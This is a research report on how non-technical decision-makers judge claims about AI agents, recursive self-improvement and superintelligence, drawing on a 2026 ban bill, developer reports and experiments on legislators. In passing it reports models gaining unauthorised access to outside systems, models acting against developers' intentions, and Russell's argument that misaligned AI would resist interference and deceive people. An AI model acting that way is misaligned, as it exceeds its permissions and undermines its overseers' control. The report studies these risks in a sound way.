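# How leaders without technical training form and revise their views on autonomous and self-improving AI

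## Who the decision-makers are and what they have to judge

Most of the people who decide how AI is developed, bought and regulated cannot check technical claims about it themselves. Members of the US Congress are one example. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that the next Congress may have to vote on, in full or in a narrower form. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

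The bill's text makes it hard for a member deciding how to vote to work out what the ban covers. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical account in a libertarian magazine, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the bill, without a definition. The bill instead lists six "precursor" traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. The first is a capacity to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research. Yet Casar told journalists that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, a sympathetic report that explains the term as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

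AI already speeds up AI research, but no developer has reported a system that builds its successor alone. A member who supports the bill in order to prevent such a system may also be voting to outlaw tools that AI companies use every day. A sponsor could make the serious argument that a ban has to take effect before the dangerous system exists, but a member can weigh that argument only after noticing that the bill also covers existing tools.

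### The people who decide

In this report, a non-technical decision-maker is a person with authority over the development, purchase or regulation of AI who cannot evaluate the technical evidence directly. Most legislators fit this description. Representative Jay Obernolte is an exception, and the *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, names him as an expert. BGR also found that almost every committee in Congress was holding hearings or introducing bills on AI, so most members encounter AI as one issue within health, energy or banking.

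Legislators have small staffs and little time for any single topic. They hear from witnesses, lobbyists and constituents, and they face re-election. In the WYSO radio interview *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), the host asked Casar whether the bill had support. Casar cited a poll in which about 70% of Americans backed an immediate ban on superintelligence. He talked about fellow members of Congress only when the host asked again.

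Ministers and heads of government can call on whole departments, and some can order tests of AI systems, but they are also responsible for the economy. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by CityNews, describes President Trump as regarding the AI industry as critical to global competition and the stock market. Security officials see classified intelligence that the others do not, and their work inclines them to consider what a rival state might do with the same technology.

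Company leaders include those who use AI and those who develop it. A board deciding whether to let AI agents act on its payment systems can consult its engineers and run a trial first, whereas legislators can't run a trial of a statute. But much of the board's information comes from vendors, and it worries that competitors will move sooner. The heads of AI developers know the most about the technology and have the most money at stake. Many have technical training, so they matter here mainly as sources for the other decision-makers.

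Some lawmakers have tried to get their own source of technical information. A 2025 Senate bill, summarised on the unofficial tracking site Congress Docket, would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence and of humans losing oversight of AI.

### Agents and chatbots

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools, without a person approving each step. A chatbot produces an answer and waits for the user. The difference comes mostly from the software around the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs inside a loop with tools and memory, but not when it is called only once. On each turn of the loop, the model receives the current state, such as a file or an error message, and chooses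 an action. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI developer Anthropic, describes how the company's use of AI changed. Until 2025 its staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their own editors. By 2026 AI agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

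A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent with access to the board's payment systems may send a mistaken payment before anyone can check it. The board has to decide which accounts an agent may use, how much it may spend and who can stop it, and it can't settle those questions from a good impression of the chatbot version.

### Three degrees of self-improvement

Self-improving AI is AI that does part or all of the work of building better AI. This definition is so broad that a claim about self-improving AI means little until somebody states how much of that work the AI does.

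At the lowest degree, AI assists researchers, and people choose the problem, direct the work and review it. AI can still produce much of the output. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value.

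At the middle degree, a person gives an AI agent a defined research task and the agent completes it without help. OpenAI announced in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI estimates that by October, agents were finishing nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

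Finishing a defined task is easier than doing open-ended research, where nobody can say at the start what success will look like. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of such research. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere took two unpublished AI papers and asked their authors to write down the main research questions. They then gave agents built on frontier models (the most capable general models of the time) six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer those questions. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them based on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them.

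The highest degree is a closed loop, in which AI designs, builds and tests its successor without people. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for this and wrote in June, "We are not there yet." Its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Chen and colleagues found that a person still audited the results in nearly all the work they surveyed, but they caution that outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to publish.

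AI can speed up its own development well before it can improve itself without people. If a tool helps researchers build a better tool, the gains compound, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak loops of this kind as arguably already at work. The steps that nobody has automated limit how fast these loops run, as Anthropic found when human review of code became a bottleneck. A leader therefore has to ask separately how much faster the work is going and whether people are still checking it.

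### How a claim changes on its way to a leader

AI developers themselves use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration*, defines it as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems". Ordinary coding assistance meets that definition but falls far short of Anthropic's. When Anthropic wrote in May that AI was helping to speed up AI research, Axios called this "a process known as recursive self-improvement". *RSI Is the New AGI*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the phrase's sudden spread on social media to an Anthropic report whose data covered software engineers' productivity.

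Numbers can also change meaning in retelling. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, a measure of how long the agents ran. Kahn (2026) described this in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. Effort and output differ because an agent that runs for eight hours and fails still counts as a full workday of effort, even though it produces nothing.

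This can happen without bad faith, because developers tend to publish measurements of today's tools beside scenarios about a closed loop, and short summaries keep the more striking term. By the time the claim reaches a press release, it can be vague enough to support very different conclusions. The sponsors' announcement of 23 September, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, lists among recent discoveries that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That is fair as a remark about defined tasks, but it gives no reason to think that a closed loop exists.

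### Superintelligence, loss of control and hype

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The bill's sponsors first used a lower threshold, systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but by 23 September their wording was "exceeds", across most domains. Casar described it to radio listeners as an "AI superweapon", smarter than humans and impossible to control. His description makes danger part of the definition, which leaves little room to debate whether superintelligence would be dangerous. President Trump told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence, and ordered his administration to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump and Sanders mostly mean different things by superintelligence, although they sound like direct opposites.

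Loss of control is when people can no longer correct or stop what an AI system does. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and its developers then shut it down, containment has failed but people have kept control. Anthropic argues that the closed loop could lead to loss of control because today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and if models built their own successors, such faults could grow more frequent and harder to understand until nobody could correct them. The company also allows that well-behaved models might find safety methods that people have missed. It says it is least certain about this part of the picture.

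Hype is a claim about a system's power, for good or ill, that is stronger than the evidence offered for it. Warnings can be hype as easily as sales talk, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its warning about self-improvement while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. Axios called an earlier Anthropic announcement "a positioning play" but added that this did not make the admission less real. A motive is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it cannot show that the claim is false. Dismissals deserve the same scrutiny. For example, two rejected papers are weak evidence that agents will not do research.

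### Four kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead

A leader who cannot inspect the systems has to rely on testimony, demonstrations, incidents and personal use.

Most testimony comes from interested parties because the developers hold most of the facts. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to discuss self-improvement directly with lawmakers. Independent evaluations, run by people whom the developer neither employs nor controls, offer a partial check. Reason cites one from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. This estimate is independent support for a speed-up, but it doesn't show whether people could be removed from the work.

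Demonstrations show what happened under conditions that somebody chose. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that each side closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A minister shown only the two percentages would miss this and conclude that the researchers were redundant.

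Incidents are harder to stage. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and the bill's sponsors cited those events as reasons to act, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Leaders can't tell from such incidents how often models behave this way, because they hear about the cases that companies notice and disclose but seldom learn how many similar runs had no problems.

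Personal use may not be the most trustworthy evidence about AI, though it feels that way. A leader who has used only a chatbot has not seen an agent at work and will probably underrate it. Heavy users of AI can overrate its effects. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains. If specialists misjudge how AI affects their own work, an executive's afternoon with the product is weak evidence of how it would affect a whole firm.

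### Beliefs and positions

Belief revision is a change in what a person thinks is true or likely. It can happen without a change in the person's public position, which is what they say or support, and the position can also change without the belief. A senator might come to expect a closed loop of AI self-improvement within a few years and still oppose a pause for fear of China. Another might endorse a ban after reading the polls, without having changed their beliefs about AI.

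Confidential surveys come closest to showing what leaders believe, because respondents can answer honestly without risking their standing with voters or colleagues. But busy leaders often decline to take part, and those who agree may not be typical. Votes are on the record and have consequences, but a bill bundles many provisions, and members often follow a party cue, meaning they base their own view on the stance of their party or its leaders. Statements are plentiful, but leaders always make them with an audience in mind. Statements about what somebody else privately thinks are even weaker evidence. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns to halt frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that even people in the "let it rip" camp recognise that their position is not tenable. He may be right, but he is guessing at the private views of people he opposes.

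Spending is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, since money spent on one thing is not available for another. It can be a costly signal, an act that someone would be unlikely to take if their accompanying statement were insincere. In September, Sanders's office complained that no AI company had taken meaningful steps to back up its talk of pausing, MeriTalk reported. Within days, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended one form of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer and had later put its newest class of models under tighter security. Computing for that class fell by 59% in the week after the tighter security took effect. Other models' increased use offset about 85% of that drop, so the company gave up much less than the 59% figure suggests.

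## How legislators respond to evidence: experiments before ChatGPT

Political scientists were testing whether evidence changes what politicians think and do before most politicians had a view on AI. Observation alone can't settle this, because legislators who see evidence may already differ from those who don't. A legislator may request a report on a bill because they already like the bill, and lobbyists choose whom they visit. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators receive the evidence and using the rest as a control group. If the two groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the evidence is the likely cause.

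Field experiments take place during politicians' ordinary work, often without the politicians knowing that researchers are comparing them. The conditions are close to those of real decisions, but researchers usually record only public positions or signs of interest. In survey experiments, researchers present the evidence in a questionnaire. They can ask about beliefs directly, but the answers don't commit politicians to anything.

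### A one-page briefing from the staff

*Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer's 2018 doctoral dissertation, describes three field experiments that he ran over two years in an unnamed US state legislature. The legislature was part-time and had few staff, and its members seemed short of information. After it abolished a committee on veterans' affairs, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored (signed publicly as a supporter) fell from 12.5% to 4.7%.

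In the first experiment, Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators. He wrote one-page reports on 16 pending bills, covering the problem, the current law and the likely cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from counting towards a credit limit for students on a state scholarship, at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. He picked four of the bills at random for each of 76 House members and went through them with the member one to one, and none of the members refused.

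Members cosponsored 8.1% of bills when they had no briefing and 13.5% when they had one. That rise of 5.4 percentage points is about one extra signature for every 19 times Zelizer explained a bill to a member. In the journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), he reports a 60% increase, which sounds larger because members cosponsored so few bills without a briefing. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points.

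The visits seem to have done more than remind members that a bill existed. A reminder should have mattered less for bills that reached the House floor, where every member hears about them, but the effect was about the same for those bills (5.8 points) as for the rest (5.2). One bill also counts against the possibility that members took a visit from the caucus as an endorsement. The bill contained a drafting error, and Zelizer's briefing on it was critical. Members who had heard the briefing were 17 points less likely to vote for the bill, even though the legislature had corrected the error by then. Zelizer cautions that he singled this bill out after the fact.

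The briefings mainly persuaded members who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Unlikely supporters heard the same facts but stayed unconvinced, so the briefings widened the gap between the two groups. Zelizer also doubted that a one-page report would sway US senators on a subject as prominent as Obamacare.

### What passes between colleagues

No legislator can study every bill, so many consult or copy a colleague. Political scientists call such guidance a cue. The following year, Zelizer repeated the experiment with 81 members and 16 further bills, arranging the draw so that he never briefed two members of the same office suite on the same bill. Pooling both years, he found that a member's own briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points, and an officemate's briefing raised it by 3.5 points when the member had received none. When both had a briefing on the bill, cosponsorship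 rose by 11.8 points, more than the two effects combined, but that figure rests on only 88 pairings of a member with a bill.

The officemate effect was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and close to zero for bills that died in committee. Members apparently looked to a colleague only when they had to vote. Many had chosen their officemates, often friends from neighbouring districts, so friendship may explain part of the apparent effect of sharing an office.

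In Zelizer's third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Discussion raised cosponsorship and votes in favour, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Those members normally withheld some support from a rival's bill even when they were ideologically close to the sponsor, and discussion almost eliminated this gap. Discussion across party lines therefore narrowed divisions, whereas the private briefings had widened them. Zelizer had no firm explanation for the narrowing.

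Experiments with officials at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development give his finding some support. *Biased Policy Professionals* found that officials' ideology distorted how they read evidence, despite their explicit duty to be impartial, and that discussion might reduce some of this distortion.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

Zelizer's second-year experiment also included an outsider, a disabled veteran who had interned at the legislature and campaigned for veterans. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that he gave the same information to a separate group of members, also picked at random, and met 22 of the 24 in person. His briefings produced no detectable rise in cosponsorship, while the staffer's raised it by about 4 points.

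The other three experiments each involved around 200 members of a highly professional legislature in the Northeast. Lobbyists for colleges and universities sent information about student aid and capital grants, mostly by email, and asked members to tweet their support. The researchers again found no effect, but tweets were a weak measure. In the last of the three experiments, no legislator in either group posted a supportive tweet, so a small effect on members' opinions could easily have gone unnoticed.

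Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about policy information from lobbyists. Their best evidence is the veterans' experiment, because the staffer and the advocate gave the same information. Still, the experiment compares one staffer with one advocate, so personal manner could account for some of the gap. Lobbyists may also have more influence earlier, while a bill is still being drafted.

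### Evidence that contradicts a politician's view

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. Legislators had little reason for it when considering veterans' bills, since the subject had broad support in both parties. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Martin Baekgaard and colleagues looked for it using randomised survey experiments, which tested whether 954 Danish politicians could correctly interpret information that contradicted their existing views. They found strong support for the idea that prior attitudes bias how politicians interpret information, according to their summary in The Living Library, an online digest of governance research.

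Prior attitudes had more influence when the politicians received more evidence. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the theory they were testing holds that people resist unwelcome facts only up to a tipping point. One possible reason for the result is that a longer list of findings gives a reader more to choose from. An adviser who responds to a sceptical minister by doubling the length of the dossier may strengthen the bias.

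*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from a national survey of local and state policymakers in the US. Lee showed them established expert findings on needle exchanges, genetically modified crops and rent control. He chose issues where the evidence sometimes suited Democrats and sometimes Republicans, so that he could distinguish general deference to experts from party loyalty. He compared policymakers who saw a finding with others who did not, and also compared the same people's answers before and after seeing it. In both comparisons, policymakers' beliefs and policy preferences moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

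*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other officials would spend their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations, and that they changed their beliefs once they knew the results. Their willingness to pay is more convincing than a survey answer, because an official who only wanted to look open-minded could have claimed to be interested without paying.

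Leaders can revise their beliefs in the right direction but by too much or too little. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied this with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They asked policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers to predict the effects of development programmes, showed them results from academic studies and then asked for new estimates. An early round of the project had 400 participants, and about a third of those in its workshops were policymakers. Before seeing the results, policymakers made more optimistic predictions than the other groups and were more certain of their predictions, although they reported knowing the programmes less well. Participants then revised their estimates more in response to good news than bad, and they paid little attention to confidence intervals.

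A confidence interval shows how precise a result is, and Vivalt's *Variance neglect* treats disregard for it as a separate bias from the preference for good news. The usual statistical rule weights each piece of information by one divided by the square of its margin of error. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 5 points, give or take 2, and a study then finds a rise of 10. The official's estimate should rise to 9 if the study is accurate to within 1 point, but only to 6 if it is accurate to within 4. An official who ignores the margin might settle on 7.5 in both cases, which gives the more precise study too little weight and the less precise one too much.

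### Emails about AI in late 2021

None of those experiments concerned AI. The largest experiment that did took place about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when AI was new to many state legislators. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a leading AI think tank to email the offices of nearly every US state legislator, more than 7,300 in all. They published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

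Each office received one of six emails, which differed in content and emphasis. Some contained a narrative. One was about the growing rivalry between the US and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial-recognition software. Other emails offered expert information, with neutral facts about AI and an attached fact sheet. The control emails only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also differed in frame, the aspect of the issue they put first. Some stressed technological competition and others stressed ethics.

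The emails invited legislators to a webinar in December 2021. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on a link to read more, who registered for the webinar and who attended. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and narratives increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective, and the gap is too small to conclude that narratives did better. The competition and ethics frames also drew equal interest, and Schiff and Schiff add in an article for general readers that this held regardless of party.

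These percentages are increases over the control group's response rate, not the share of legislators who responded. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, 128 would have responded to the facts and 134 to the story. The control was a dull email in which a think tank introduced itself, so the experiment shows that offering something about AI attracts more interest than offering nothing. It cannot show that either approach is the best available.

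Clicks and webinar attendance measure attention, not belief. A legislator may open a story about a wrongful arrest and decide that the police made an ordinary mistake. Another may attend the webinar to collect arguments against regulation. Both count as successes in the data. Some of the clicks may also have come from staff who handle legislators' email. The researchers sometimes use stronger words than their measure supports. Their general article calls narratives "just as persuasive as expert information", and Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, writes that persuasive narratives can "influence legislators about AI policy". The experiment supports these claims only if "persuasive" and "influence" refer to what legislators chose to look at.

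Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which would make sense if they wanted basic information. But offices in well-resourced legislatures, with longer sessions and more staff, also engaged more. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma here, because the legislatures with the least access to information need it most and are harder to reach by email.

Research on other subjects suggests that a story that gets legislators' attention may not win their support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) found that adding local economic data to emails about research increased engagement among Democratic legislators but not among Republicans. Counting opened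 emails would not show whether a message had reduced support.

### Why the results conflict

The Danish politicians resisted unwelcome evidence, and Lee's American policymakers accepted it. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation than the choice of topics, since Lee's topics included rent control and needle exchanges, which are controversial. The Danes had to interpret information themselves, which leaves room for a motivated reading, whereas Lee gave his respondents a conclusion that experts had already drawn. Respondents can still reject such a conclusion, but it is harder to misread. Strength of attitude may also matter, since a county official who mildly dislikes needle exchanges has less to defend than a politician who campaigned against them.

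The findings are also more compatible than they look, because people can move towards the evidence and still be biased. Suppose two politicians rate a needle exchange at 20 and 70 out of 100, and after reading the same research they rate it at 30 and 85. Both have moved towards the evidence, as Lee's respondents did, but the one who disliked the idea moved less, so the gap has grown from 50 points to 55. Zelizer's briefings had a similar effect on cosponsorship, except that hardly any of the unlikely supporters moved.

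The studies are also difficult to compare because each measured a different thing. Lee recorded beliefs and preferences stated in a survey, and some respondents may have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Zelizer recorded public signatures, which matter more to colleagues and voters, but legislators can give or withhold them for reasons unrelated to belief. The Schiffs measured an earlier step, whether an office wanted to know more. A leader could respond strongly on one measure and hardly at all on the others.

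### Which findings should carry over to AI

The results about colleagues and staff are the most likely to apply to AI, because they depend more on how a legislature works than on the subject of the bill. A member who must vote on a ban on superintelligence without time to read its list of forbidden traits will probably ask someone they trust. One briefing could therefore influence several members, whether it is good or mistaken, since colleagues who rely on a cue have no separate check on it.

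In the experiment with the veterans' advocate, the bills drew on statutes, official cost estimates and academic research, all of which a caucus intern could look up. With AI, developers hold most of the facts about frontier models, so a legislature's own staff often have to repeat what those companies told them. Legislators who discount what interested parties say may also discount developers' accurate warnings along with their sales talk. They might treat the campaigners who later briefed parliamentarians about AI risk the same way, since those campaigners had a cause of their own.

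It is less clear how far motivated reasoning applies to AI. Early evidence may influence legislators more than it would on rent control if they have no existing view of AI to defend. But they probably have firm opinions about business regulation, policing or China, and can judge AI by those. Legislators were already doing this before ChatGPT. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi described a study of votes on 181 state AI bills through 2022, which found that Democrats and liberal legislators were more likely to support consumer protections on the use of AI. The parties have since moved further apart, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), so the openness that the Schiffs saw in 2021 is a poor guide to how legislators would treat the same emails now.

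Their emails also concerned policing and rivalry with China, which a legislator can picture without technical help. Nobody in that experiment had to judge whether an AI agent could escape its operators' control or build its own successor. There is no settled expert finding on those questions like the one Lee presented, and forecasts vary widely. Jack Clark's forecast of when a model will train its own successor, for example, is one informed person's judgement, with no confidence interval. Vivalt and Coville's participants made little use of confidence intervals even when they had them. A minister with the same habit could give Clark's forecast as much weight as a measured result.

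## First alarm among officials and executives, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year after the Schiffs sent their emails. Few researchers had asked politicians about AI by then, but Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues had surveyed 524 local US officials that spring. They repeated the survey with 504 officials in May and June 2023, and compare the two sets of answers in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025).

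CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls local politicians, drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The main questions were the same in both years, but the second sample was new. The results therefore show how officials as a group answered before and after ChatGPT's release, but not whether any individual official changed their mind.

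### What moved among local officials

Officials' views changed most clearly on regulation. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The second sample contained slightly more Republicans than the first, so a change in party mix can't explain the rise.

Officials also became gloomier about the long run. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative.

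Officials also predicted particular effects of AI for the years 2025 to 2050. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation, and 48% expected fewer jobs in their community, while 17% expected more jobs. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of these expectations between 2022 and 2023, and they conclude that views of AI's effects do not appear to have shifted.

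That conclusion depends partly on how the analysis counts the many officials who answered "I don't know". The main analysis counts them as neutral, which pulls the averages towards the middle. When the researchers instead treated those answers as missing and estimated them statistically, expectations worsened significantly for jobs, misinformation, the economy, democracy and quality of life. Expectations for jobs worsened by a little over a third of a point on a five-point scale. Expectations about surveillance hardly changed in either analysis, perhaps because so many officials already expected more of it in 2022.

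The officials' public position changed a lot, while their beliefs about specific harms changed modestly, if at all. Their support for specific policies, such as stronger antitrust law or a tax on companies' use of robots, did not change measurably either, although each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, which makes a change harder to detect. People can easily agree that government should regulate AI without having a rule in mind. More than half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

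The survey had no questions about loss of control, AI agents or self-improving AI. The officials' more pessimistic view of the century could equally reflect fear of AI escaping human control or fear of unemployment. The second round also took place just as prominent researchers were warning of human extinction from AI, so the survey can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of those warnings.

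### A poll of chief executives

In June 2023 the Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld polled chief executives at his online Yale CEO Summit. Egan reported the results for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. Of the 119 who responded, 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years and 8% said it could within five. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

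The respondents were not a random sample of executives. The summit was invitation-only, according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023). About 200 chief executives joined it, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023) wrote in Fortune, so the figures leave out many of those present. The theme was AI, and the participants included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to the blog post *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023). Executives who attend such an event may take AI more seriously than their peers. So few responded that the 8% amounts to about ten people.

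The word "could" is a bigger problem because it covers very different probabilities. An executive who puts the chance of extinction at one in two and another who puts it at one in 10,000 can both truthfully say that AI could destroy humanity, though only the first has a reason to drop everything else. As CNN described the options, the alternative was to say that it could never happen, so an executive who thought extinction possible but extremely unlikely had no good answer.

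Another result from the same poll suggests that the respondents had not settled their views. In a separate question, 58% said that people were not overstating the potential catastrophe of AI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% said both this and that AI could never destroy humanity. They may have had a lesser catastrophe in mind or answered too quickly.

Headlines about the poll grew more alarming as the news spread. CNN's used "could", Fortune's used "fear", and Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* presented a possibility as a prediction. Sonnenfeld told CNN that the findings were "pretty dark and alarming". A week later, he and Tian complained of "paralyzing societal alarmism" when they wrote about how large companies used AI. The executives also seem to have had mixed views, since 87% of them said that AI's opportunities were not overstated.

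### Letters and signatures

Two public appeals brought researchers' alarm to the attention of politicians. In March 2023 about 1,100 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

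The one-sentence statement offered no data, forecast or argument, so its only evidence was the list of names. A minister who can't assess the technology still has good reason to take notice when the people building it say that it might kill everyone. But the company heads gave up little by signing, and their companies went on developing AI. Hinton's signature is stronger evidence because he had resigned from Google to speak openly about the risks. Giving up his job suggests that he meant what he said, though a sincere expert can be wrong.

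Counting eminent researchers could not settle the question anyway, because they disagreed. Taylor reported that Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun worked for Meta, which also had a commercial interest in the answer. He compared AI to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, he said, because nobody had invented one, and engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. The analogy holds only if developers of advanced AI get the chance to learn from early failures, which Hinton and Bengio doubted.

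### The Senate hears from experts

In July 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee took testimony from Bengio, Amodei and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. All three had signed the extinction statement, so the senators did not hear from anyone who rejected it.

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* supports its claims about existing systems with documented cases. Two lawyers had paid a fine for citing court cases that ChatGPT made up. Researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules instead, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 that they predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. In an exercise at MIT, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them, all in an hour.

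Russell had no such cases for loss of control and relied on reasoning. He argued that a machine pursuing a badly chosen objective has reason to resist interference, acquire resources and deceive people, because all of these help it reach the objective. He used a story from physics to answer the objection that such machines were far off. In 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that they are wrong about AI, and a sceptic could reply with a list of breakthroughs that never came.

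Russell thought that larger language models alone were unlikely to match people in all areas and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. He mentioned AI agents only briefly, citing Auto-GPT, an early agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. He also told the senators that nobody yet knew how to define the systems that pose an existential risk, or the "precursor" systems that might lead to them. Sanders and Casar tried to write such a definition into law three years later.

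Amodei told the senators that Anthropic's own tests showed AI tools could already supply some of the missing steps in making biological weapons, and that they might supply all of them within two to three years. He said the results had disquieted US officials whom the company had briefed. His evidence rested more on measurement than anything the senators heard about loss of control, but it came from a developer, and the forecast was an extrapolation.

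Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, then told the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. They had not said that. Blumenthal was paying close attention, but he had merged two forecasts. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he expected truly autonomous systems to take longer. Bengio replied that superhuman AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away.

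Blumenthal was alarmed but did not support a pause. He wanted licences for high-risk AI development, independent testing and a new agency. He said a pause would not happen because the industry was in a gold rush.

### Closed forums and the Bletchley summit

That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed-door forums on AI. The forum on 29 November covered "doomsday scenarios". *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) gave the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Bourgon told the senators that current systems posed no existential threat. He expected later systems to pose one, because AI had quickly overtaken people at tasks such as chess once researchers automated them, and because nobody understood how the new systems worked internally. If developers built AI smarter than humans before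 solving these problems, he wrote, the most likely outcome was human extinction.

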